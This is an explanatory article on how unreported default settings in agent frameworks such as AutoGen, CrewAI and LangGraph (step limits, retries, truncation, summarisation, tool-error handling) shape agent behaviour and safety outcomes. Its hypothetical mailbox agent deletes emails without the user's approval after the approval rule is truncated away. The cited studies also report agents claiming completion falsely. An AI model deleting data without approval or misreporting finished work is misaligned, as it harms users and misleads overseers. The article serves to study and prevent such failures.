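# Hidden defaults in agent orchestration frameworks and their effect on safety outcomes

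## What is an orchestration framework, and when is a default hidden?

A large language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot search a mailbox, run a program or make a payment on its own. An agent combines a language model with software that carries out such actions when the model's output calls for them, then returns the results to the model. An orchestration framework is a software library that runs one or more agents and passes messages between models, tools and other agents. Well-known examples include AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph. Developers use these frameworks to avoid writing the same connecting code for every application.

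Some code has to set how long a run may go on, what happens when a conversation grows too long for the model, and what text the model receives when a tool breaks. The framework provides a default for each, meaning the value or behaviour in force when the developer sets nothing. CrewAI's *Agents*, part of that framework's documentation, has a table of 28 agent attributes, of which the developer must set three. The 25 optional ones include a limit on iterations, the number of retries after an error and the automatic summarising of long conversations. Such settings belong to the scaffold, meaning all the software and fixed prompts around a model in a given run. Many papers call it a harness.

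### The agent loop

The user's request becomes the first message in a conversation. The framework then goes through the same steps again and again:

1. The framework sends the conversation to the model, with a description of the available tools.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a search for messages more than two years old.
3. The framework runs the tool. The model never touches the mailbox directly.
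4. The framework appends the result to the conversation.
5. A rule, the termination condition, determines whether the framework returns to step 1.

*Agent Loop*, from the documentation for Strands Agents, another agent library, lists the reasons a model call can end. Normally the model finishes without requesting a tool, and the loop exits. If the model requests a tool, the loop repeats. The run can also be cancelled from outside, or the model's reply can reach its maximum length, which ends the loop with an error because the model cannot continue from a partial reply. Frameworks commonly add a step limit, which is a fixed cap on turns, iterations, messages or graph steps. A run can therefore end because the model has finished or because it has reached the step limit, and the last message does not always show which.

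The model keeps no record between calls. On each call, it works from the conversation the framework sends, which has to fit the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. If the framework has deleted or rewritten part of the conversation since the last call, the model has no original to compare it with. Settings that look clerical can therefore change what an agent does.

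When a system has more than one agent, one agent can transfer a task to another, along with some or all of the task's history. This is called a handoff. Agents can also call each other as tools. In a sample program in the README of Microsoft's *AutoGen*, a general assistant can consult two expert agents, one for mathematics and one for chemistry. A setting returns only the expert's last message to the assistant, so the assistant doesn't see the expert's earlier work.

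When two agents exchange messages, ending the conversation is a separate problem from ending either agent's turn. In an example from AG2, a framework descended from AutoGen, a planner and a reviewer each reply automatically to every message they receive. The channel between them never closes by itself, so the sample program closes it after four messages. AG2 also offers a "consulting" channel, which closes after one question and one reply, so the same two agents would stop at different points depending on the channel.

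### AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph

AutoGen, developed at Microsoft Research, treats a task as a conversation. Agents take turns adding messages in a two-agent chat or a group chat. In a group chat, they speak in a fixed order or when a selector picks them. A conversation has no natural end, so when the agents stop depends largely on the termination condition.

The name AutoGen now covers several codebases. Early users knew version 0.2. On 11 November 2024, AG2 announced a fork, a separate copy of the code to be developed independently under a new organisation. Microsoft released its own successor, version 0.4, in January 2025. In its announcement, *AutoGen v0.4*, Microsoft called the version a complete redesign and said users had struggled with the old architecture and with limited ways to debug runs and intervene in them. One layer, AgentChat, stayed close to version 0.2 so that developers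 could migrate their programs.

Microsoft (2025) then introduced Microsoft Agent Framework, which merges AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, the company's other agent library. It promised at the time to keep supporting both older projects. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of the framework on 3 April 2026 and urged AutoGen users to migrate. According to its README, AutoGen is now in maintenance mode and community managed, Microsoft will add no new features, and new users should use Agent Framework. AG2 has also been redesigned. According to its *Release History*, AG2 1.0 is a new design, and the code derived from AutoGen continues as AG2 Classic.

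| Code | Package name | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen 0.2 | pyautogen, fixed to version 0.2 | Replaced by 0.4 |
| AutoGen 0.4 and later | autogen-agentchat | Maintenance mode |
| AG2 Classic | autogen or ag2-classic | Critical and security fixes only |
| AG2 1.0 and later | ag2 | Active development |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | agent-framework | Active development |

In November 2024, the package name "pyautogen" installed AG2's code. Microsoft has since regained control of the name, which now installs the newest Microsoft version unless the developer asks for 0.2, according to the notice in Microsoft's *pyautogen*. A paper that reports using "AutoGen" may therefore refer to any of several programs with different defaults. Migration can also change behaviour. Microsoft maps AutoGen's standard assistant directly onto an agent that, by default, keeps calling tools until a result is ready.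 Developers who follow the mapping get this behaviour even if their old program did not have it.

CrewAI organises agents as a team with tasks to perform. One agent might be a researcher who gathers material and another a writer who turns it into a report. An agent can pass work to another if the developer allows delegation. Each agent has a role, a goal and a backstory written in ordinary prose, which CrewAI describes as shaping the agent's behaviour. The framework inserts this prose into its own prompt template unless the developer supplies another. Much of the scaffold in a CrewAI run is therefore text, some of which the developer may never have read.

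LangGraph, from the company LangChain, represents a run as a graph. Its state is shared data, such as the conversation so far. Its nodes are functions that read the state, do some work (often a model call) and return updates, and its edges determine which node runs next. LangChain's *Graph API* explains that work advances in rounds and that the run ends when no node is active and no message is in transit. A step limit stops runs that don't end this way. By default, each update to an item of state overwrites the old value, but the developer can attach a rule for merging them. A conversation stored without such a rule would keep only its latest update, although LangGraph also has a ready-made message store that appends. LangChain's *LangGraph overview* describes the framework as low-level and refers developers who want a prebuilt agent loop to the separate LangChain library, so the name LangGraph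 alone does not identify whose loop ran.

*Agentic AI Frameworks* (Derouiche, Brahmi and Mazeni, 2025) draws much the same contrast between conversation, roles and graphs. It relies on official documentation and observed implementation patterns, and such comparisons go out of date quickly. Its table lists only short-term memory for LangGraph, but LangChain now advertises memory across sessions too.

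### A run in a mailbox

In a hypothetical run, a user with 6,000 emails asks for old newsletters and expired notices to be deleted, and adds that nothing should be deleted without approval. The developer has built two agents. The sorter can search and read mail, and it lists candidates for deletion. It then hands the task to the cleaner, which can ask the user questions and delete messages. The developer wrote both role descriptions, connected the tools and left every other setting at its default. Those defaults affect the run at five points.

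The first is how the framework handles a tool error. Suppose the mail server times out while the sorter is checking which senders the user has ever answered. The framework has to add something to the conversation. The failure is signalled if it adds a message marking the call as an error, and unsignalled if it adds an empty result marked as a success. An empty list looks like evidence that the user never wrote to any of the senders, so personal correspondence may end up among the candidates.

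The second point is the retry, an automatic or model-chosen repeat of a call that appeared to fail. Repeating a search only takes extra time, but suppose the user has approved deleting the 200 oldest messages in the newsletter folder. The server deletes them, but its confirmation gets lost. Repeating the command deletes the next 200, which nobody approved. The framework can guard against this by sending an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service carry out the request at most once. After a retry or a pause for human input, a LangGraph node runs again from its beginning and repeats any action it had already taken, so LangChain recommends idempotency keys or a check before each write.

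The third is truncation, which shortens the conversation by deleting part of it, usually the oldest messages. Each email the sorter reads adds to the conversation, and after several hundred emails the text no longer fits the context window. The oldest message is the user's request, which contains the approval rule, so the rule is deleted. The sorter can continue because the recent messages show what it was doing. It then passes the remaining history to the cleaner, which starts work without having received the rule.

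The framework may instead have a model summarise the older messages, which is the fourth point. Automatic shortening, whether by truncation or by summary, is called compaction. A summary might accurately record that the user wants old newsletters removed and that the sorter has found 1,140 candidates so far, but omit the rule, though a better summary would keep it. CrewAI describes its automatic summaries as retaining key information, yet advises developers to turn them off for legal or medical tasks that need the complete context, and to let the run halt.

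The fifth point is stopping. The step limit may end the run while the sorter is still reading and the mailbox is untouched, or between two batches of deletions. If the limit is too high to take effect, a cleaner without the rule can work through all 1,140 candidates.

In this example, the rule exists only as a sentence in the conversation. Fewer of these paths would lead to an unapproved deletion if the delete tool itself checked for approval. Microsoft's Agent Framework lets developers mark a tool as requiring human approval, and AG2 gives an example of a tool that pauses to ask a person before it acts. Truncation or a poor summary cannot remove a check like that, though a retry after the check could still repeat an approved command. But the developer has to add the check. Derouiche and colleagues concluded that most of the frameworks they reviewed need external logic or manual set-up to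 enforce safeguards robustly.

### Hidden defaults, failure and harm

A hidden default is a default that affected a run but does not appear in the report of that run. Suppose the developer repeats the mailbox task 100 times and publishes a score with the model's name and the words "built with AutoGen". The default step limit cut 40 of the runs short, but the report omits the limit, so it is a hidden default. If the developer had reported the limit, it would still be a default, but readers could take it into account. If the limit had been 10,000 steps and no run had passed 60, it would not have affected the results. A limit that the developer chose on purpose but forgot to report is an unreported choice rather than a hidden default, although readers are no better off. Reporting the exact version number helps because readers can then look up the value. The framework's name is not enough, because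 AutoGen has several code bases and LangGraph's default step limit has changed between releases.

Two measures describe how a default affects outcomes. The failure rate is the share of runs that do not complete the task correctly. The harm rate is the share of runs with a prohibited, damaging or deceptive outcome. A run can count towards both rates, only one, or neither.

They can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a grader counts the mailbox task as complete when the old newsletters are gone. Let *r* be the share of runs that reach the deletion stage, and assume that all of those remove the newsletters. Let *h* be the share of those same runs that delete something without approval, and assume that no harm can occur earlier. Then:

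failure rate = 1 − *r*

harm rate = *r* × *h*

If *h* is 0.1 and a low step limit gives an *r* of 0.3, the failure rate is 70% and the harm rate is 3%. A higher limit might raise *r* to 0.9, which would cut the failure rate to 10% but triple the harm rate to 9%. The agents would be as careful as before, but more runs would get far enough to delete something. In practice *h* might rise as well, since longer runs are more likely to overflow the context window and lose the rule. An evaluator who measured only completion would call the higher limit an improvement.

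The trade-off depends on the harmful step coming late in the run. Suppose instead that the cleaner, with the user's approval, moves a whole folder to the trash and then restores the messages the user wants to keep. If the run hits its step limit between those two actions and the trash empties overnight, stopping early causes the user to lose those messages, and the run counts as both a failure and a harm.

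## What do AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph do when the developer sets nothing?

The three frameworks differ in whether and how they stop an unconfigured run. CrewAI's documented default lets an agent work for 20 iterations before it must give its best answer. LangGraph's long-standing default is a limit of 25 graph steps, after which it raises an exception that ends the run unless the developer's program catches it. AutoGen 0.2 caps the number of automatic replies and then asks a person whether to continue, while a team in version 0.4 or later has no termination condition unless the developer supplies one.

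AG2's *Ending a chat* covers the older AutoGen design, which continues as AG2 Classic, and Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.conditions* covers the newer one. The main references for LangGraph are LangChain's *ToolNode*, which covers tool errors, and its *Changelog* (2026), which covers what each release added. The dates in the table come from the documentation. "Unchecked" means that no value for that default has been verified against official documentation or source code.

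| | AutoGen | CrewAI | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 0.2 line: cap on automatic replies, then a prompt to a person. 0.4 and later: none until the developer adds a condition (undated pages, checked December 2026) | 20 iterations, then a forced best answer (3 June 2026). From 1.15.29, also a stop after five identical tool calls with identical results (5 December 2026) | 25 graph steps, then an exception (JavaScript, 23 November 2026; Python before 1.0, August 2025). Later Python releases: uncertain |
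| Retries | Unchecked | 2 after an error (3 June 2026) | No count listed for a node without a retry policy (changelog to September 2026) |
| Truncation | 0.4 and later: depends on the agent's context object; default unchecked | Summaries instead. From 1.15.29, a preview replaces an oversized tool result (5 December 2026) | No built-in trimming listed (changelog to September 2026) |
| Memory and summarisation | Unchecked | Automatic summary when the conversation outgrows the window; separate direct calls share no history (5 December 2026) | Summarisation is an add-on in LangChain 1.1.0 (November 2025) and built into Deep Agents |
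| Tool errors | Unchecked | Governed by a failure policy; default unchecked (1.15.29, 5 December 2026) | Invalid arguments: message to the model. Failures inside the tool: exception (23 September 2026) |

### What each step limit counts

LangGraph's limit counts graph steps, which LangChain calls super-steps. Every active node runs in a step, and several can run at once. A model call normally takes one step, and the round of tool calls that follows takes another, however many tools run.

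Steps are easy to miscount. On LangChain's forum, nirgi's post *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* described a run with a limit of 50 that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without reaching it. Another user, pawel-twardziak, used the JavaScript library's source code to work out that the tool calls fell into about 16 rounds, so the run used roughly 33 to 35 steps.

Some of a developer's own additions also use up steps. A hook is a function that the framework runs at a fixed point, for example to log a message before each model call. Let *N* be the number of model calls, *b* the number of hooks that run once per run, and *h* the number that run before or after every model call. If every model call except the last leads to a round of tools, pawel-twardziak's count simplifies to:

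steps = *b* + *N* × (2 + *h*)

A limit of 25 allows 12 model calls with no hooks, but only six with two hooks around each call. A developer who adds logging can therefore halve the maximum length of a run without changing the limit. Hooks that wrap a model or tool call don't count toward the limit, because they run inside an existing node.

The formula is only a guide. If nirgi's agent had one hook at the start and one before each model call, as assumed in the reply, the run would have taken 52 steps, yet it did not hit its limit of 50. Either the agent had fewer hooks or the count is slightly off, and the Python library may build its graph differently.

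In the mailbox example, the sorter could not get through 6,000 emails in 12 model calls unless each call requested many searches at once. LangChain acknowledges in *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, its help page for the error, that complex graphs may reach the default limit naturally, although the usual cause is an endless loop.

CrewAI's iteration limit applies to each agent, not to the whole crew, so five agents with one task each could use 100 iterations in total. CrewAI sets no default limit on execution time or requests per minute, so the iteration cap doesn't determine how long the run will last.

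The figure of 20 is in doubt because 25 is also cited as the default for the same setting. CrewAI's June documentation gives 20 in both its table of attributes and its sample code, but documentation can lag behind code, so settling the question would require checking the source code. A developer can check the default in a particular installation by creating an agent without the setting and printing its value.

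The older AutoGen design has three similar-looking limits that count different things. The group chat limit counts rounds, and each message is a round, including the opening one. The two-agent chat limit counts turns, and both agents speak in each turn. The cap on automatic replies counts only one agent's replies, and the framework checks it when that agent is next due to speak. In AG2's example, the agent that opens the chat has a cap of two, and the chat runs to six messages.

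The same number therefore allows very different amounts of work:

| Setting | Unit | What a limit of 20 allows |
|---|---|---|
| AG2, `max_round` | Messages in a group chat | 20 messages |
| AG2, `max_turns` | Round trips between two agents | 40 messages |
| AG2, `max_consecutive_auto_reply`, set on the opening agent | That agent's automatic replies | 42 messages |
| AutoGen 0.4 and later, `MaxMessageTermination` | Chat messages, without internal agent events | 20 messages |
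| CrewAI, `max_iter` | Iterations of one agent | 20 iterations for each agent |
| LangGraph, `recursion_limit` | Graph steps | About 10 model calls without hooks |

An evaluator cannot give agents in all three frameworks an equal budget by setting the same number in each.

### Whether LangGraph's limit is still 25

The default recursion limit is well documented for older versions. LangChain's Python documentation gave it as 25 in August 2025, before version 1.0, and its JavaScript documentation still does. In *How to set recursion_limit for create_agent (v1)?*, from October 2025, the developer UK59 quoted an error from LangChain's new version 1 agent, which had stopped at 25.

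Two LangChain pages give only indirect evidence of the default recursion limit in later Python releases of LangGraph. LangChain's *recursion_limit* gave the limit as 25 in August 2026, but it documents a configuration object in LangChain's core package, which is separate from LangGraph. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, from July 2026, mentions 25 as LangGraph's default limit while explaining a different constant, and a comment like that could easily go out of date. Neither page rules out a higher limit in some 1.x releases, so an evaluator has to read the value from the installed package.

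Both language versions raise the same exception when a run exhausts its steps. According to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*, the limit prevents infinite loops, and the remedy is to raise it; the sample code sets it to 1,000. When a run reaches the limit, an ordinary call returns the error and none of the agent's work. In a reply to nirgi, pawel-twardziak recommended preserving that work by saving the state after each step or reading it as the run proceeds.

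### AutoGen before and after version 0.4

AG2 lists seven ways for a chat to end in the older design. A chat can end when it runs out of turns, when an agent recognises a closing message or uses up its automatic replies, or when a person types "exit". A group chat also ends if it has no next speaker or if a rule sends it to an explicit end point. Finally, the developer can write a reply function that ends any chat.

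When a closing message arrives or an AG2 agent reaches its cap on automatic replies, the next step depends on the human input mode. AG2's basic agent class defaults to TERMINATE, which prompts a person, who can type a reply or "exit". Pressing Enter without typing anything ends the chat after a closing message, but lets the agent reply automatically again if it has only reached its cap. With NEVER, the chat ends at once in both cases. An evaluator who runs hundreds of chats overnight has nobody to answer the prompt and will probably choose NEVER, so the evaluated system stops by a different rule from the one an ordinary user gets.

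The developer has to set the test for a closing message on the agent that receives the message. If the test is on the agent that writes "DONE!", the other agent replies and the chat continues.

AG2's default pattern for group chats ends the conversation when an agent finishes and has no rule for what comes next. If the developer of the mailbox system forgot to write the rule that passes control from the sorter to the cleaner, the run would end after the sorter produced its list, without changing the mailbox or reaching any limit.

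From version 0.4 on, Microsoft's AutoGen uses stopping conditions, which are separate objects that the developer attaches to a team. Its reference lists 11 of them. Some stop a run after a set number of messages, tokens or seconds, and others stop it after an event, such as a handoff to a named target or the result of a particular function. The counting conditions have no hidden default maximum because the developer has to supply the number. The message condition requires a maximum, and the token condition raises an error if it gets none. The hidden default in these versions is to have no stopping condition at all, which matters most in runs that never finish by themselves.

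Two smaller defaults affect when these conditions are met. The message condition leaves out agent events unless the developer includes them, so activity inside an agent's turn does not count toward the limit. The text condition checks messages from every agent unless the developer names specific agents. If the stop phrase were "task complete" and the sorter quoted an email containing those words, the team would stop.

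In versions 0.4 and later, a standard assistant also defaults to one tool iteration per turn: the model requests tools, the framework runs them, and the turn ends. In a team that alternates between two agents, the cleaner could therefore get its turn after the sorter's first search. The assistant takes its conversation history from a context object, and the choice of object determines how much of that history the model receives.

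Microsoft Agent Framework changed the tool default, so its standard agent keeps calling tools until a result is ready. The sorter could then finish all its searches before the cleaner's first turn. A developer who kept the old program's cap of 20 messages would allow far more tool calls than before.

### When the conversation outgrows the window

CrewAI summarises long conversations by default. Up to release 1.15.28, it did so only after the model provider rejected a request as too long. From 1.15.29, it measures every request before sending it and summarises the earlier conversation if the request exceeds the model's context window.

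CrewAI assumes a smaller window than the model's real one. It uses 85% of the size listed for the model in a bundled catalogue, so for a model listed at 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), summarising would start at 170,000. If the model is missing from the catalogue, CrewAI uses a default for the provider. For several common providers, including OpenAI and Azure, this is 8,192 tokens, of which CrewAI uses 6,963. A custom model class that doesn't report its own window gets 4,096.

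Suppose each email takes up 300 tokens. With the catalogued model, the sorter could read up to about 560 emails before the first summary. With a newly released model that the catalogue doesn't list, it could read about 23, even if the new model's real window were just as large. The user's rule about approval would be summarized much earlier, and probably many more times. Evaluators are also likely to test newly released models.

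Release 1.15.29 also changes how CrewAI handles large tool results. If a result exceeds a quarter of the context window, the model receives a short preview and a reference to a temporary file, which it can read in sections with another tool. For the uncatalogued model, a quarter of the window is about 1,740 tokens, or six emails. The agent may then act on the preview without reading the rest. CrewAI still delivers a result in full if the tool call failed, the developer marked the result as the final answer, or the model requests tools in plain text.

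If a developer turns summaries off, CrewAI raises SystemExit when a conversation gets too long. Python programs use SystemExit to quit, and a general error handler doesn't catch it because Python doesn't class it as an ordinary exception. One overlong conversation could therefore end a program that is running a whole batch of tests.

As an exception to these rules, CrewAI does not summarise the conversation or defer large tool results while an agent works through the steps of a plan it has made. Planning is off by default, so turning it on also changes how the agent handles a long conversation.

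Whether a LangGraph agent summarises its history by default depends on which LangChain package the developer builds on. The LangChain library offers summarisation as middleware, code that the developer adds around the model call. Deep Agents, a more complete agent package from the same company, has summarisation built in. Since version 0.4.0, it has also summarised when certain model providers report a context overflow, and has kept the full history in the graph's state. An auditor could therefore recover the original conversation, even though the model worked from the summary.

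A plain LangGraph run probably sends the whole stored history to the model, since summarisation is an add-on, though the changelog does not explicitly document this. If so, a run whose history outgrew the context window would fail with an error from the model provider, while the same task in Deep Agents would continue from a summary.

### Tool errors and retries

By default, ToolNode, LangGraph's ready-made component for running tools, catches errors caused by invalid arguments from the model and returns a descriptive message that the model can use to correct its request. It re-raises exceptions from the tool itself, so a mail server timeout in the mailbox example would stop the run unless other code handled the exception.

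Developers often want the agent to continue after a tool error, and one setting makes ToolNode catch every error and pass the details to the model. They can also replace the details with a fixed sentence, but then the model can't distinguish one failure from another, such as a server timeout from a permission refusal. No error-catching option helps when a tool fails without raising an error, for example by returning an empty list, because ToolNode has nothing to catch.

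CrewAI defaults to two retries "when an error occurs", but the description does not specify whether a retry repeats one call or the agent's whole task. The difference matters if the agent has already deleted a batch of messages before the error occurs.

LangGraph's retries depend on policies attached to nodes. Version 1.2.0, released in May 2026, added optional time limits and error handlers for individual nodes. When a node exceeds its time limit, LangGraph discards what that attempt wrote to the graph's state and applies the retry policy. Discarding those writes does not undo actions outside the program, such as a deletion on the mail server. The error handler runs only after the retries are exhausted. Time limits and error handlers are available only in Python, not in JavaScript. LangChain also offers middleware that retries failed model calls, but the developer has to add it.

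CrewAI 1.15.29 introduced a limit on repetition that the developer cannot change. If an agent calls one tool with the same arguments and gets the same result five times in a run, the framework stops the task with an error. The five calls need not be consecutive, and CrewAI's retry setting does not apply to this error.

This limit will stop many agents stuck in a loop, but it could also stop an agent that is waiting for a slow job and receives "pending" five times. Caching makes that more likely. CrewAI caches tool results unless the developer turns caching off, and cached results count towards the five, so an agent that checks on a job again may get the result of its first check instead of the current status. No setting controls the limit, so even a careful list of an experiment's settings would omit it.

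### Defaults that changed between releases

CrewAI's documented default model was GPT-4 in version 1.14.3 and still GPT-4 in June 2026, but by 5 December it was gpt-6-luna. A developer who never chose a model and upgraded in between could have switched models without editing a line of code. The code that runs the agent also changed. In the 1.14.3 documentation, direct calls to an agent run on a component called LiteAgent, but in the December pages they run on the same executor as agents in a crew.

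LangChain changed the defaults of Deep Agents in a single release, version 0.7.0, on 24 July 2026. It emptied the basic prompt and removed the planning tool from the standard agent, which cut the input for one turn from 5,395 tokens to 1,895. LangChain reported no loss of quality on its own evaluation suite. That result covers the agent's performance and doesn't include a harm rate.

The same release means an agent's mistakes can do more damage. Before 0.7.0, writing to an existing file produced an error, but now the tool overwrites the file. The package also gained a tool that can delete a directory and its contents. If an agent confuses two file names, the same model output that would previously have produced an error, giving the agent a chance to notice, now destroys the older file.

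Deep Agents can also vary its defaults by model. Since version 0.6.0, developers have been able to register profiles that can change the prompt, tools and middleware. The framework applies a profile automatically when a program selects a particular provider or model. The profile for OpenAI's Codex, for example, keeps the planning tool that most agents lost in July. A comparison of two models in the same version of Deep Agents may therefore also be a comparison of two scaffolds.

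LangChain's approval middleware can currently combine several tool calls into one request for human approval. Version 1.4.6 added a mode that pauses separately for each call, and LangChain also plans to make this mode the default in the next major release. A reviewer of ten proposed deletions would then face ten pauses instead of one, and might examine each deletion more closely or approve them by habit.

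Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists five small releases of LangGraph between 5 and 20 November, ending with 1.2.24. CERN's *langgraph 1.2.24* (2026), a mirror of the package index, confirms the last date. ToolNode comes from a companion package with its own version number. On 19 November, LangChain fixed a fault in that package that had kept state changes made by a developer's tool-call wrapper from reaching the tool. Before the fix, a wrapper meant to limit what a tool could see might have had no effect. Readers cannot tell from "LangGraph 1.2" alone whether a run included the fix.

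### Why a framework's name does not identify a configuration

Some defaults depend on the computer that runs the program. According to its June documentation, CrewAI takes its default model from an environment variable, a setting stored outside the program, and uses GPT-4 only if that variable is not set. NewReleases' *github langchain-ai/langgraph 0.3.10* records that LangGraph's default step limit became configurable in a similar way in March 2025. A forum reply in *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)* quotes the line of code, which uses the variable's value if there is one and 25 otherwise. Two people can therefore run the same program on the same version of LangGraph and get different limits.

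The way a developer starts the run can also affect which limit applies. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf, a user of LangChain's hosting service, had set the limit to 100 in the program. This worked on rkauf's own machine, but the hosted copy still stopped at 25. The environment variable did not help either. rkauf thought the service replaced it with an empty value unless the caller passed a limit with each request.

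Another developer, whose agent ran behind a further library, CopilotKit, described the same symptom in *I had set recursion_limit=100, but got error “Recursion limit of 25 reached”*. Someone who replied suspected that something overwrote the limit when the run started, but the developer searched CopilotKit's code and found nothing that did. These individual reports show that the value written in a program can differ from the value in force, but they do not show how common the problem is.

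"Built with LangGraph" therefore doesn't specify the language, the versions of several packages, the environment, or how the run was started. In CrewAI and Deep Agents, the choice of model also matters, because it can affect when the framework summarises or which tools it offers. Even exact package versions would not have identified the step limit in rkauf's run, because the same code stopped at 100 steps in one place and 25 in another. That would have required a record of the limit in force during each run.

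## What happens when a run has no working limit, or reaches one?

If a run has no working limit, the framework keeps calling the model and its tools until the model signals that it has finished, the software detects another reason to stop, a person intervenes, or something outside the program fails. When a run reaches a limit, the framework may raise an exception, make the model give a final answer, or return the unfinished work. Depending on which it does, an agent or scorer that reads the result may assess the same unfinished task quite differently.

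### Signals from the model, the software and a cap

In the mailbox example, the cleaner could stop when the model writes that it has deleted all the old newsletters, when the program searches the folder and finds none, or when the run reaches 20 iterations. The model's statement may be wrong. The program's search checks the mailbox itself, but somebody has to write such a check for every task. The cap works without any information about the task, so reaching it doesn't show whether the work is done.

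*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends several independent stopping rules, including a verified goal, a cap on iterations, a check for lack of progress, and a budget for tokens, time or money. A run counts as successful only if it stops because the goal was verified. The progress check might end a run when the last three outputs are identical or the same error keeps returning. CrewAI's new stop after five identical tool calls is a check of this type.

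*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined how 17 frameworks decide whether to continue after a turn. In ordinary use, 13 relied on a signal that the model generates, and three (LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify and Semantic Kernel) relied on the framework's own state or counters. The paper left CrewAI unclassified because CrewAI's documentation describes the iteration limit but not how a run ends normally. Wang and colleagues chose widely used frameworks to cover the field rather than a random sample, so 13 out of 17 is not an estimate for frameworks in general.

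Frameworks use different signals from the model to end a run. In AutoGen's tutorials, the model has to write a keyword. LangGraph's prebuilt agent stops when a reply contains no tool call, although developers who build their own graph can make it stop based on its state instead. In smolagents, another agent library, the model has to call a special tool to deliver its final answer.

A framework that stops a run when the model makes no tool call can end it before the task is done. OpenHands, a coding agent, marks a run "finished" whenever the model replies with text alone, even though it also has a status for stuck agents. If an agent deleting newsletters wrote "I will now delete the second batch" without calling the tool, the run would end with half the newsletters still in place.

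Wang and colleagues also tested two of these rules, using eight model set-ups in 12 simulated scenarios. Agents that had to write a progress marker completed 13.0 percentage points fewer tasks than agents whose runs stopped when a reply had no tool call. False claims of completion ended only 1.6% of the marker runs, but missing markers ended 22.7%. Under the no-tool-call rule, 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent wrote text when it should have acted. Only the marker agents had reporting instructions in their prompts, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference. Both signals can fail, but the test used single agents in a purpose-built system, so the percentages may not apply to a team in AutoGen or LangGraph.

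### How IAL-Scan searches for loops without a limit

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built IAL-Scan, a program that searches an agent's source code, without running it, for what they call infinite agentic loops. These are paths through the program that can keep triggering model calls, tools, other agents or workflow steps with no effective limit. "Infinite" describes what the code permits, so a loop that normally ends after three rounds still qualifies if only the model's output can end it.

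IAL-Scan works in five steps:

1. It translates each project into a common description of its loops, model calls, tool calls, stored data, exits and limits. This includes steps that the framework carries out implicitly, such as a handoff.
2. It connects these elements in a graph. An edge might represent a retry after an error, the dispatch of a tool, or one agent's call to another.
3. It searches the graph for feedback paths, which lead from a point in the program back to the same point. It discards common harmless loops, such as those that page through search results.
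4. For each remaining path, it identifies what decides whether to go round again (a counter, the model's output, a tool result or an exception) and checks whether a limit covers the whole path.
5. A language model filters out likely false alarms. Two of the researchers then read the code behind each remaining report independently.

One of the loops was in the code that connects bisheng, an open-source project, to a model provider. The code keeps calling the model as long as the model's last reply contained a tool call. Each web search adds two messages to the conversation, so the input grows with every call. The code's command to leave a loop exits only a smaller loop inside the main one.

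Limits on nested loops often fail in a similar way. Suppose the cleaner has a cap of 20 iterations, and the mailbox developer adds a checker that sends it back to work until the folder looks right. The cleaner's count resets each time the checker rejects the result, so after *n* rejections it may have used 20 × (*n* + 1) iterations without any single run exceeding the cap. Hou and colleagues therefore don't count a cap on an inner loop as a limit on the outer loop.

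The reverse can also happen, when a limit on the outer loop doesn't count the iterations of an inner one. In NVIDIA's ai-virtual-assistant, a loop calls the model again whenever the reply is empty, each time adding a request for "a real output" to the conversation. The code is written like a LangGraph node. If it runs as one, all its model calls happen within a single graph step, so LangGraph's step limit would never stop them.

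AutoGen has a comparable gap. According to Microsoft, a team checks its termination condition only after each agent finishes its response, so the condition can't interrupt an agent that is stuck in a loop within its own turn.

### What IAL-Scan found

Hou and colleagues collected 6,549 agent projects from GitHub. The first four steps produced 340 candidate loops in 264 projects, and the language model reduced these to 74 reports. The researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9%. In the six false alarms, a limit did cover the loop but was hard to find in the code. In one project, the loop was finite because of a default of three iterations that the developer never wrote down.

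| Framework | Confirmed failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 23 | 16 |
| AutoGen | 22 | 15 |
| LlamaIndex | 6 | 2 |
| LangChain's AgentExecutor | 5 | 3 |
| CrewAI | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 4 | 3 |
| Google ADK | 3 | 3 |
| Semantic Kernel | 1 | 1 |

LangGraph and AutoGen account for 45 of the 68 failures, but that may be because they are more common in the collection. Comparing the frameworks' risk would require knowing how many projects use each one. AutoGen's count fits its defaults, since newer versions set no termination condition and 14 of the 68 failures were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. LangGraph's count is harder to interpret because LangGraph has a default step limit, and Hou and colleagues treat a framework's default limit as sufficient. Some of the 23 loops may sit inside a single node, where the limit has no effect, but the researchers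 do not explain each case.

The 0.7% rate (47 of 6,549) is not the share of all agent projects with such a loop, because the collection contains only public Python projects with at least one GitHub star, built on eight frameworks. IAL-Scan also misses loops. When the researchers repeated the filtering twice on the same 340 candidates, it kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures, so the original run may have discarded real ones too. Two other AI-based methods found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed, but they covered only the 264 projects that already had a candidate. The other 6,285 projects had no second search.

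The 0.7% could also overstate the problem, because the researchers confirmed the failures by reading code, not by running the agents. A loop that the model could prolong forever might in practice end after two rounds nearly every time.

### Stop rules missing from configuration files

Many developers describe an agent in a configuration file that lists its model, prompt, tools and limits. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) develops a mathematical language for these files, in which an agent is a function that can call itself at most *n* times. Liu proved that such an agent stops within *n* iterations, whatever the model does, provided that every model call and tool call finishes. A call to a mail server that never answers would not finish, so a step limit doesn't replace a time limit.

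By the same reasoning, a research agent limited to 20 iterations could make at most 40 calls if each iteration has one model call and one tool call. In Liu's test it made 15. The maximum would be higher in frameworks that let the model request several tools at once.

Liu analysed 663 raw configurations from GitHub to find out how agents stop when they have no explicit tool for ending the run. Six mechanisms turned up:

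- a cap on iterations
- a phrase in the model's output
- a limit on turns between agents
- logic inside the framework
- an end point in a workflow
- a ban on further delegation

A simple check of the configuration file could not detect most of these, so the first version of Liu's checker raised false alarms in about 82% of cases.

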